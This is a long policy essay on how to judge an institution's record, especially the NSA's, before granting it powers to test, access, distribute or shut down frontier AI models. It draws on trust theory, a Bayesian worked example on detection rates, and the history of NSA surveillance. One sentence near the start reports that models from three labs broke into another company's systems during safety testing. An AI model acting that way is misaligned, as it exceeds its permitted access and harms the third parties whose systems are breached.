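# Weighing an overseer's record before granting it power over AI

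## Oversight and access powers over advanced AI

Oversight of advanced AI means testing the most capable AI systems, deciding who may use them and, if necessary, stopping them. An overseer is an institution that holds oversight powers or access rights, or that someone has proposed should hold them. Oversight powers are the authority to test, classify, delay, restrict or stop a system. Access rights are permission to see or use a system or its internals, for instance before the public can. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time.

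Oversight of advanced AI in the United States began under President Biden as a voluntary arrangement. The leading companies agreed to share details of their models with a small new unit in the Commerce Department, later named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the spring of 2026, the developer Anthropic held back a model called Mythos for fear of what hackers might do with it. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, a central role in assessing such models. In August, a top NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

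Few institutions are equipped to oversee advanced AI. Testing a model's hacking ability, for example, requires skilled hackers, secure rooms and some legal standing. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, describes the NSA as having some of the government's strongest technical cyber talent. It also lists the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have classified facilities and long experience with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But the NSA has a documented history of unlawful surveillance, and the laboratories once belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974 after years of complaints about how it regulated its own industry.

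The alternative agencies have limited resources. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement left after a few months. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, has lost about a third of its staff in a year, by Horizon's account. The developers know their own models best, but they too have had accidents. In August, Meta became the third major laboratory, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Anyone granting powers over AI must therefore choose among institutions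 whose records are bad, short or almost nonexistent.

### The powers

"Access" and "oversight" are imprecise terms, and an institution may be fit for one power but unfit for another. Five powers are worth distinguishing: testing a model, seeing it before release, using it, choosing who else may use it, and stopping it. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) has separate clauses for testing, early access and the choice of "trusted partners", and it disclaims any power to license models.

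Testing looks like the most harmless oversight power. A dishonest or careless tester may pass a dangerous model or label a safe one dangerous, but these are among the easier mistakes to correct, because a second team can test the same model and compare results. That check is impossible when one office sets the standard, applies it and keeps it secret. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, raised the concern that the NSA's new role could give safe models a reputation for danger. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot see or contest the classified benchmark behind the label. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the US arrangement, nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch an error.

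The danger of early access is that the overseer keeps what it learns from the model. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find some that nobody has yet repaired. An agency with a spying mission has a reason to keep these flaws secret, because it can use them to break into computers. Guariglia (2026), testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called this "zero-day hoarding" and gave the example of EternalBlue, a flaw that the NSA discovered and that criminals and foreign states later exploited. Such a leak can harm people who have no connection to the agency or the model, and no court can reverse it once attackers know about the flaw.

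Using a model raises a separate concern because it adds to what the institution can do to people. Under Section 702, a law that lapsed in June 2026, US agencies could collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. They also collected the messages of Americans who were in touch with those foreigners. Running large language models over that store would expand what the government can do with it and erode the rules on its use, according to an analysis at the law and policy forum Just Security. A companion piece makes the same point about the location and communications records that agencies buy from commercial data brokers. Before such models, people had some protection because nobody had time to read everything.

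The extreme case is the use of AI for armed force. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis and argues that this probably prevented something worse. In an army that relied on obedient software, fewer people would be in a position to refuse. Forethought's worst case is a coup, which may do permanent damage if it succeeds. This case is speculative, but it explains why the right to use a model without supervision calls for more caution than the right to test one.

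The power to decide who else may use a model does its harm slowly. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to extend Mythos to about 70 more companies, for a total of about 120, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The White House opposed the plan. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, gave two reasons: security, and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic replied that computing power was no constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). An institution that both oversees a model and competes with other customers for computing power will find it hard to show which role motivated its objection. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) pointed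 out that by August about 100 organisations had been approved for access to restricted models under unpublished criteria. A firm left off such a list has no way to prove why, and meanwhile its systems remain open to attack through weaknesses that its competitors can repair in their own.

Stopping a model is the bluntest and most visible of these powers. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch both off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company believed the trigger was a minor way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained in the same statement that the government should be able to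 block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair process set in statute. De Mooy puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days. It also disrupted banks, hospitals and universities that had built on the models. They noticed at once, and such a visible shutdown brings pressure to justify or reverse it. If an overseer instead leaves a dangerous model running, the mistake can go unnoticed until the harm is done.

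The five powers are hard to separate fully in practice. A tester has to see the model, and a good test of its hacking ability finds real security flaws, so granting the power to test carries some of the risks of early access. A legislature can still permit testing without letting the tester keep the model for surveillance work or help decide which companies get it next.

### Four kinds of bad record

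People who call an institution untrustworthy may have quite different failures in mind.

Abuse of power is the clearest kind of failing in an overseer's record. An institution abuses a power when it breaks the law or its own rules in using it, or uses it for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. For example, an analyst might look up a former partner in a surveillance database, or an agency might use the same database against its critics.

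Concealment means hiding conduct from the courts, lawmakers or public entitled to know about it. It should be considered separately because it makes the evidence about all other conduct less reliable, since an institution's record depends both on how it behaved and on how closely anyone was watching. Silence alone does not prove concealment. Days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Because the instruction came from the administration, it is little evidence of whether CAISI's staff are honest, but outsiders can no longer judge the quality of their work.

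Incompetence is failure without bad intent. An agency may lack the staff, money or skill for the job, or may make mistakes. This is not misconduct, but it can do the same harm. An agency that misses a dangerous capability because its best engineers have left lets through the same model as one that deliberately ignores the capability.

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, warned of this in the new federal review of frontier models. They argued that if the government shares the rules only with the largest companies, those companies may shape the rules and entrench their own products. ABC News reported in November that CAISI's staff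 had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers worry about political interference and about CAISI softening its findings in deference to the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might finally bring it some money.

The distinction matters because fixing one kind of failure can worsen another. A larger budget helps an incompetent agency but makes an abusive one more effective. Keeping an overseer at a distance from the industry protects it against capture but cuts it off from the engineers who understand the models. The NSA needs secrecy to keep adversaries from learning what its tests can detect, but secrecy also makes it easier for the agency to conceal what it does.

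### The candidates

The proposals for who should hold these powers draw on six kinds of institution.

- Intelligence agencies, the NSA above all, have hacking expertise and secure facilities, and they do most of their work in secret.
- Civilian agencies such as CAISI (which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) and CISA have more open habits and fewer resources.
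- Courts and legislatures can authorise, forbid and investigate, but Forethought finds that legislatures often lack both access and technical capacity, and the secret court that supervised Section 702 approved the general procedures without deciding whom the NSA targeted.
- Developers understand their models better than anyone and have the strongest commercial interest in a favourable verdict.
- Private auditors would inspect developers from outside, an idea that appears under the name "independent verification" in the draft U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).
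- International bodies could act for countries with no vote in Washington, few of which would accept the NSA's word on an AI system, as Hickok argued in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026).

Some proposals fall between these groups. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, wants federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to carry out outside checks. These centres already do classified work for the government and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

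Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans picked the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation drew 21% each, while 17% of respondents trusted none of the options. The poll measures trust, the belief that an institution will use a power as promised. It is weak evidence of trustworthiness, which is how likely the institution is to do so. The two most popular choices are a loose category of people and an agency that does not exist, so neither has much of a record to judge.

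### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that an institution proven to have abused its powers should get none over AI. An institution that has broken the rules on one secret power has shown how it behaves when it expects no scrutiny, and powers over AI would often be used in secret too. Those who grant the powers are mostly not the people at risk from their misuse. The powers are also hard to take back once an agency has built staff and routines around them. Hickok argues that secrecy is built into an intelligence agency's mission and culture, and that decisions taken in secret can run against the public interest while outsiders have little means of contesting them. On this view, an agency's skill does not justify granting it the powers, because skill makes abuse more effective.

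The other intuition is that someone will hold this power even if an overseer is refused it. If a capable public institution is shut out, the person who decides what a frontier model may do, and for whom, is likely to be a company executive nobody elected. Critics of Anthropic expressed this view early in 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, told Fortune (2026) that a defence company that is more selective about its customers than the law requires is asking for a "corporatocracy", with executives in control of foreign policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's chief executive "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do", Axios reported. Sam Altman, who heads Anthropic's rival OpenAI, was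 more neutral. According to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, he called for a debate on whether elected governments or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI.

These two views are less contradictory than they sound, because the first compares an institution with a standard of conduct and the second compares it with whoever would hold the power instead. An agency can fall short of the standard and still be the better choice. It can also fail both comparisons, which people who hold the second view tend to overlook because they assume that the public side is the accountable one. Whether it is accountable depends on how the government acts. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told Axios that when an agency regulates through its contracts, the agency that negotiated the contract gains enormous power and in effect sets policy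 for the whole administration. Voters have little control over terms they cannot read. A company that declines to sell something is also not governing anyone by doing so, and the interviewer Robert Wiblin is among those who reject the charge that Anthropic's refusal was undemocratic.

Some writers reject the choice between trusting AI companies and trusting the government. EFF wrote that the public "should not have to rely on a small group of people", whether chief executives or Pentagon officials. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls for new legal limits on military uses of AI and stronger protections for companies that sell to the government, so that less depends on anyone's good intentions. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and asks for published thresholds, fixed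 time limits and a right of appeal. These proposals are attractive, but the institutions with the worst records mostly broke laws that already applied to them. New rules will do better only if something about the institution, or the people watching it, has changed.

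## What a record of misconduct says about future conduct

An agency's record includes only the misconduct that someone discovered. Anyone using it to decide whether to grant the agency power over AI has to estimate how much misconduct went undetected and judge whether the people and pressures behind the known cases are still in place. Political theorists have long studied these problems, mostly in work on trust and constitutional design, and elementary probability helps keep the estimates consistent.

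### Trust as a judgement about interests

In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2002) treated trust as a judgement about what another party has reason to do. He called one common ground for it "encapsulated interest". A person trusts someone on this ground when she believes he values their relationship and so has his own reasons to take her interests into account in the matter at hand. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers, for example, has such a reason not to cheat them.

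On this account, a legislature considering an overseer should ask what the agency would lose by breaking its word to different parties. The NSA needs funding from Congress and models that developers could withhold, so it has some reason to keep its promises to both. It has much less reason to consider the interests of a small foreign company whose software has a flaw the agency wants to exploit. Past misconduct matters because it shows whose interests an agency was willing to disregard and what it risked by doing so.

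*Finding Trust in Government*, a paper on rival theories of trust, quotes Hardin's conclusion that trusting a government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most people in a large modern state, because they know too little about officials' interests. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, replied that "impossible" was an overstatement and that people's trust in a whole system deserved study of its own. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply that idea to AI. They argue that the public cannot assess each AI system, so its trust depends on whether rules exist and whether somebody visibly enforces them. If rule-breakers go unpunished, the rules lose their legitimacy. An overseer's record should therefore include what happened after an abuse. An agency that dismissed the officers responsible is a better candidate for power over AI than one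 that promoted them.

*The Obligations of Government & the Responsibilities of the Governed*, an essay in *Dædalus*, warns that trust can be misplaced and lead to "being conned or worse". In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, because a false promise fails if others can easily see through it, and this makes misplaced trust hard to avoid. She added that commentators seldom report trustworthy conduct, and that no set of examples can show whether a person or a profession is trustworthy in general.

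O'Neill is right that a record can't prove how an overseer will behave, but a legislature choosing an overseer, or deciding to choose none, needs only a better estimate than it could make without the record. She advises narrowing the question. People usually need to know whether a particular claim or commitment is reliable, and they can look for evidence of honesty, competence and motivation to judge that. For example, one might reasonably trust the NSA to find the flaws in a piece of software but distrust its promise to report them all.

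### Supposing every official a knave

An older tradition tries to avoid the judgement. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a government "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. He thought the maxim was "false in fact" but sound as policy. He wrote that honour restrains most people in private life, but restrains them much less when they act in a body, because their own side will approve of whatever serves the common cause. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, the whole assembly behaves as if none of them cared about the public. The same reasoning explains how an agency full of decent people can acquire a bad record.

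Hume thought there were remedies besides prohibitions. The House of Commons of his day controlled the money and could have taken over the rest of the government, but it did not. He thought this was because the Crown had many offices to give away, so most members would have lost personally if the Commons had stripped the Crown of power. A designer who follows Hume therefore asks who inside an institution would suffer if it overreached, and tries to make sure there are enough of them.

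An overseer's record hardly matters if every overseer gets the checks suited to a knave. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) gives the usual case for such strictness: people exploit whatever they can, and the harm grows disproportionately as conduct worsens, so the worst case deserves more weight than the average one. It objects that rules written for knaves "crowd out" civic virtue. People who feel controlled from outside stop motivating themselves, and people whose good faith goes unacknowledged lose some of it. The loss may spread to areas the rules do not cover.

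Their main evidence comes from Swiss tax returns. The cantons differ in how much citizens decide directly, through meetings, referendums and initiatives. Frey and his co-authors compared the share of income that taxpayers concealed in 1965, 1970 and 1978, controlling for audits, fines, tax rates and incomes. In the most directly democratic cantons, the concealed share was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, and in the purely representative ones it was about four points above. Neither the frequency of audits nor the size of fines had a statistically significant effect on concealment.

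These results are suggestive, but they apply poorly to overseers of AI. Cantons that hold many referendums may differ in other ways that make people honest about tax. Taxpayers also act mostly as individuals, whereas Hume worried about organised bodies whose members reassure one another, as those of an intelligence agency do. Checks can also protect good conduct. An analyst under pressure to run an improper search will find it easier to refuse if an outsider reads a log of every search.

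In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, Frey (2002) calls for laws that are strict enough to deter exploitation but still convey trust in citizens and politicians. The criminologist John Braithwaite is closer to Hume, and wants to build distrust so deeply into institutions that people can safely trust one another in their daily dealings. For instance, a rule that two people must approve every search does not imply that either is dishonest.

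O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, criticised the targets and league tables that British governments had imposed on public services. Schools had reason to choose easier exam boards, hospitals had reason to favour whichever procedures shortened their waiting lists fastest, and the police spent so long on paperwork that they brought fewer cases to court. Her alternative, "intelligent accountability", leaves an institution some room to govern itself but obliges it to explain its successes and failures to independent people with the time and experience to judge them. For an AI overseer, a few engineers with security clearance who could rerun its tests would come closer to this ideal than an annual error count like those auditors compile for the FBI.

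Such engineers are scarce, and answering them takes an agency's time away from its work. Legislators therefore cannot watch every overseer as closely as Hume's maxim would require. They have to decide where the checks should be strictest, and an agency's record is one of the few guides they have.

### Patrols, alarms and secrecy

How much a record of misconduct reveals depends on how people looked for misconduct. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe patrols as centralised, active, direct and costly, with Congress reading an agency's documents, commissioning studies, sending observers and holding hearings. With fire alarms, Congress sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to monitor the agency on its behalf. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress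 that seldom patrols is not necessarily neglecting its duty, because complaints direct its attention to where people have grievances.

Alarms work well as a check on an ordinary regulator. A factory owner who loses a permit knows about the decision, knows which office made it and can complain to a member of Congress. Secrecy removes one or more of these conditions. A person whose messages an agency has read does not know it. A developer cannot see the benchmark behind a classified verdict, as Koopman objected. When criminals attack a hospital through an unrepaired flaw, the hospital cannot find out that an agency already knew about the flaw.

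Congress then has to rely on patrols (its own routine monitoring), which secrecy also hampers. *When Should Secrets Stay Secret?* (Lester, 2012) describes intelligence work as an extreme case of the general problem that officials know more than the people who supervise them. Very few interest groups or private citizens can see into the agencies, so committees, courts and internal watchdogs have to stand in for the public, with occasional help from the press.

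A patrol will discover little if the agency chooses what it sees and when, as the CIA's detention and interrogation programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001 illustrates. By Lester's account, the agency told only a few members of Congress about the programme, in differing detail, and some of them could not tell whether they had been briefed before or after it began. Jane Harman, a member of the House of Representatives, objected, but it remained unclear what anyone did about her objection or what power a member in her position had to change the programme.

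Scholars have often assumed an answer to the question of whether oversight works. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that assumes expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it away, and another that assumes legislative oversight is enough to prevent this. For any particular agency, the answer depends on its detection rate, the share of its misconduct that its watchers discover. The rate may also vary between a single agency's powers, since a shutdown is public at once, but a software flaw the agency keeps secret may never come to light.

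### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a record reveals at different detection rates. Suppose that 30% of agencies are abuse-prone and the rest are sound. Over several years, an abuse-prone agency commits a serious abuse with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.2. Watchers discover a fraction *d* of these abuses and make no false reports.

Among 1,000 such agencies, 300 are abuse-prone and 270 of those commit an abuse. Of the 700 sound agencies, 140 do. If watchers catch 80% of abuses, they document 216 cases at abuse-prone agencies and 112 at sound ones. If they catch 10%, they document 27 and 14. Either way, about 66% of the agencies they catch are abuse-prone. The formula, which is Bayes' rule, gives the same answer because *d* cancels out:

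P(abuse-prone, given a documented abuse) = (0.3 × 0.9 × *d*) / (0.3 × 0.9 × *d* + 0.7 × 0.2 × *d*) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

In a clean record *d* does not cancel, because some clean agencies behaved well and others escaped notice:

P(abuse-prone, given a clean record) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.9*d*) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.9*d*) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.2*d*)]

With a detection rate of 80%, a clean record lowers the probability from 30% to 12.5%. With a rate of 10%, the probability falls only to 28%, barely better than with no record at all. If agencies never changed, an agency under weak scrutiny would need fifteen clean periods in a row to give as much reassurance as one clean period under strong scrutiny.

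To choose between agencies, we also need to estimate how much harm their future abuses would do. Suppose a detected abuse does 1 unit of harm and an undetected one does 10, because nobody stops or repairs a harm that nobody has found. If detection rates stay at 80% for a well-watched agency and 10% for a poorly watched one, an average abuse does 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 units of harm at the first and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 at the second. Multiplying each figure by that agency's probability of an abuse in the next period gives its expected harm.

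| Record | Detection rate | Probability that the agency is abuse-prone | Probability of an abuse in the next period | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented abuse | 80% | 66% | 66% | 1.85 |
| Clean | 80% | 12.5% | 29% | 0.81 |
| Documented abuse | 10% | 66% | 66% | 6.01 |
| Clean | 10% | 28% | 40% | 3.63 |

Between two agencies under equal scrutiny, the one with a clean record is always the better choice. But a closely watched agency with a record of misconduct, whose expected harm is 1.85, is a much better choice than a clean agency that hardly anyone watches, whose expected harm is 3.63. The closely watched agency is about 1.7 times as likely to commit an abuse, but an abuse at the barely watched one does more than three times as much harm on average.

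This ranking depends heavily on how harmful hidden abuse is, and it reverses if an undetected abuse is less than about 2.2 times as harmful as a detected one. That might be true of a one-off error in a test report, which does its damage whether or not anyone finds out, but probably not of a hoarded software flaw, which stays dangerous until somebody fixes it.

The ranking also depends on the detection rates staying as they are. The clean agency would become the better choice if reformers could raise its rate from 10% to more than about 60%, or if the tainted agency's rate fell below about 50%.

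The ranking also depends on the assumption that sound agencies sometimes commit serious abuses. If the probability of their doing so were below roughly 0.02, a documented abuse would come close to proving that an agency was abuse-prone, and the agency with the clean record would rank higher despite the poor scrutiny. The 30% figure matters much less, because changing it doesn't reverse the ranking as long as it is the same for both agencies.

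The example leaves out deterrence. Good watchers prevent abuses as well as finding them, which would favour the well-watched agency further. Abuse-prone agencies may also be better at hiding their abuses, as O'Neill's argument implies. If watchers caught 80% of abuses at sound agencies but only 40% at abuse-prone ones, a documented abuse would raise the probability that an agency is abuse-prone to 49% instead of 66%, and a clean record would lower it only to 25%. The calculation also leaves out the good that an agency would do with the power, and the option of giving it to neither agency.

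Penalising documented abuse without asking how likely abuse was to be detected is a bad habit in choosing overseers. Legislators who do this favour institutions that nobody has examined, and they give every agency a reason to keep inspectors out and stop reporting its own violations. A young body such as CAISI also deserves some caution, because it has had no scandal comparable to the NSA's but has had little time or power to cause one.

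### When the past is a poor guide

The calculation treats an agency's character as fixed, although agencies change. If there is an even chance that events since the abuse have turned the agency back into an average one, the probability that it is abuse-prone falls from 66% to 48%. Even certainty about the change would lower it only to 30%, the starting probability for an agency with no record. Reform can make old evidence irrelevant, but the agency would still have to behave well under observation to lower the probability to 12.5%.

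Agencies most often point to new leaders as evidence that they have changed. If Hume is right that people misbehave in groups because their colleagues approve, this evidence deserves less credit than it usually gets, since a new director works with the same colleagues, who still approve. It would be stronger evidence if the officials who ran an abusive programme left, or if the agency adopted a new rule about whom it promotes. Turnover can also make an agency worse, since the people responsible for a good record may have left.

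The incentives behind past misconduct can remain after everyone involved has left. Six days after the 2001 attacks, when fear of another attack was intense, President Bush signed the finding that allowed covert methods against al-Qaeda's leaders, as Lester notes. An abuse that grew out of such an emergency is much better evidence of how an agency will act in the next emergency than of how it will act in quiet years. Powers over AI are likely to matter most in a crisis, such as the discovery that a rival state has a dangerous model, so misconduct under pressure deserves more weight in judging an overseer of AI than in judging an agency that issues permits. But if an agency once broke the rules to protect a budget or a programme that no longer exists, Hardin's account gives a reason to discount the episode.

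It is hard to judge a reform by the number of documented abuses, because the reform may change conduct, detection or both. If a new law halved the number of abuses at an agency but raised the detection rate from 10% to 80%, documented abuses would quadruple and the agency would appear to be getting worse. A falling count is also ambiguous, since either better behaviour or fewer inspectors could cause it. A count is informative only alongside an independent measure of how hard people were looking, such as the share of files that auditors drew at random.

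The hardest inference is from how an agency used an old power to how it would use a new one. Misuse of a surveillance database is strong evidence about how an agency would behave if it could use language models on the same database, because the temptation and the victims would be the same. It is weaker evidence about whether the agency would grade a model's hacking ability honestly, since the staff who run the tests may have nothing to gain from a false grade. Concealment is evidence about a wider range of powers than other misconduct is. Outsiders have to rely on an agency's reports about any power over AI that it exercises in secret, so an agency that misled a court about wiretaps is also less credible as a tester.

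Good scrutiny of an agency's existing work may not carry over to its new power over AI. Judges and auditors who have spent years learning how an agency handles intercepted messages may have neither the clearance nor the training to examine a classified AI benchmark. If the tainted agency's detection rate fell from 80% to 10% when it took up the new power, its expected harm in the example would rise from 1.85 to 6.01, well above that of the clean agency that hardly anyone watches. A legislature that prefers the NSA because outsiders already watch it closely would therefore have to ensure that those outsiders can also see the AI test files.

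## The NSA, from the 1975 investigations to the end of its phone-records programme

The US government has given the NSA new surveillance powers several times after learning how the agency used its old ones. In the 1970s Congress exposed the agency's spying on Americans and created a court to supervise such surveillance. In 2001 the president told the agency to bypass that court. From 2006 the court supervised a programme that covered most Americans' phone calls. In 2009 it cut off the agency's normal access to the records, then restored it six months later. These decisions are unusually well documented because the government has since declassified many of the court's orders and the agency's explanations.

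### Telegrams and watch lists

In 1945 the NSA's predecessor began Project SHAMROCK, in which the main American telegraph companies let it copy messages that entered, left or crossed the United States. Analysts searched the copies for intelligence and evidence of crime, and passed what they found to the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. The copying continued without warrants for thirty years, and at its peak the NSA was collecting 150,000 messages a month.

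A second project, MINARET, searched intercepted messages for particular names. It grew out of a list the NSA started in 1962 of people travelling to Cuba. From 1967, as protests against the Vietnam War spread, the agency added Americans whom the FBI suspected of violence or of links to foreign radicals. The lists eventually covered nearly 6,000 foreigners and about 1,700 organisations and US citizens. The NSA's director, Lew Allen, testified in 1975 that the agency had issued more than 3,900 reports on the Americans. According to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee*, the watch list included Senators Frank Church and Howard Baker, who both later sat on the committee that exposed it.

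In December 1974 the *New York Times* described a large CIA operation against American dissidents. Prompted by that report, the Senate voted 82 to 4 a month later to set up the committee, with Church as chair, to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee had 150 staff and interviewed 800 witnesses over sixteen months. It also uncovered COINTELPRO, the FBI's campaign to disrupt political groups. Its final report, published in April 1976, ran to 2,702 pages and had support from members of both parties.

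Before the 1975 investigations, Congress had hardly scrutinised the intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, many people thought the subcommittees nominally responsible for the agencies were too close to them to be objective. Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. Church said that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog". Anyone who judged the NSA by its documented misconduct in 1970 would have found an almost clean record, even though SHAMROCK had been running for 25 years.

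### The committees and the court

Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and in the House of Representatives in 1977. In 1978 President Carter ordered the intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", and Congress soon wrote that duty into law, along with a duty to report illegal activities. The committees could see secret documents and had a say over budgets, so they could do the routine monitoring that secrecy prevents the public from doing.

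Until 1978, presidents approved national-security wiretaps on their own authority. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of that year required the government to apply to a new body of sitting federal judges for surveillance inside the United States. The government had to show this body, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court), why it wanted to monitor a specific person, place or account.

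The court heard only the government's side. This was normal for individual warrants, since a judge considering an ordinary search warrant also hears only from the police. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) says that former FISA judges had been comfortable with hearing one side in those cases. The board is an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch that reviews counterterrorism programmes. But the same judges told the board that they would have made much better decisions about whole new programmes if someone had argued against the government. Congress had not designed the court to rule on whole programmes, and the court received no such requests in its first quarter-century.

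### Bypassing the court

In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails without warrants. He also let it collect metadata in bulk, meaning the details of a communication apart from its content, such as which numbers were on a call, when it took place and how long it lasted.

Bush justified each authorisation by finding that an extraordinary emergency existed, and he renewed the finding every month or two until 2007. The inspectors general of several agencies later concluded that the programme had become "a permanent surveillance tool". In the Brennan Center for Justice's *Strengthening Intelligence Oversight* (2015), eighteen former staff members of the Church Committee said the warrantless surveillance defied Congress, which had intended FISA to be the "exclusive means" of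 collecting foreign intelligence inside the country.

Some of the overseers created in the 1970s knew about the programme, because the administration had told key members of Congress and the FISA Court's presiding judge. But members briefed in secret cannot warn the public or most of their colleagues, and a judge can rule only on the applications the government files. The first check to have some effect came from inside the executive branch. In 2003 Justice Department lawyers began to doubt that every part of the programme was legal, and in March 2004, after a long internal dispute, Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata.

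The government then asked the FISA Court to approve the same collection. The law required the information to be relevant to an investigation, and almost none of it would be. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly still granted the request in July 2004. She reasoned that the NSA needed all of the data to find the few communications that mattered, and that the court should defer to senior officials' judgement on this.

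The government took the collection of phone records to the court two years later, for reasons that had little to do with oversight. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting calls and emails without warrants. Phone companies had also been handing over calling records, and they grew nervous when *USA Today* began investigating this. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, their concern led the government to seek a court order compelling them to cooperate. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which gave the interception of content a legal basis too. In both cases the NSA gained lawful authority, or what the court accepted as such, for something it had already been doing without a warrant.

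### What the court approved in 2006

The government based its application on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May 2006. His ten-page order contained rules for handling the records but no opinion explaining why the law permitted their collection.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later pointed out that Section 215 provided for records to go to the FBI, but the phone records were to go to the NSA. The government's legal memorandum did not discuss this, or whether a court could order companies to hand over, day after day, records that did not yet exist. Another federal law forbids phone companies to share customer records with the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include a Section 215 order. The government raised that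 problem with the court only in late 2008. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that sued over the programme, blamed the delay in considering such arguments on the absence of any opposing party.

Congress was debating whether to renew Section 215 in the same months and amended it in March 2006. The plan to base the phone-records programme on that section never came up in the public debate because the programme was secret.

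Under the order, phone companies sent the NSA their new call records every day. The records listed the numbers involved and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA could keep them for five years. An analyst had to start each search from a number for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist organisations, and only seven officials could approve a starting number. The analyst could then look up every number that had been in contact with the starting number, every number in contact with those, and the contacts of that second group.

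If each number had been in contact with 100 others, a single search extending three steps could return 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 numbers, just over a million. The rule about suspicion was therefore the main protection for everyone whose records were in the database. The court renewed its approval about every ninety days, relying each time on the NSA's report of how it had applied the rules.

### The alert list

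On 9 January 2009, Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA, where the discussion turned to an "alert list". They emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood how the list worked, according to the US government's *Memorandum of US* (2009), filed with the FISA Court in February. On 15 January the government notified the court of a violation.

The alert list was software that compared incoming call records with thousands of phone numbers of interest to analysts and alerted them to any match. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March, the list held 17,835 numbers on 15 January 2009, of which 1,935, about 11%, had met the suspicion standard. The NSA had been running thousands of unapproved numbers against the records every day since the court first authorised the programme.

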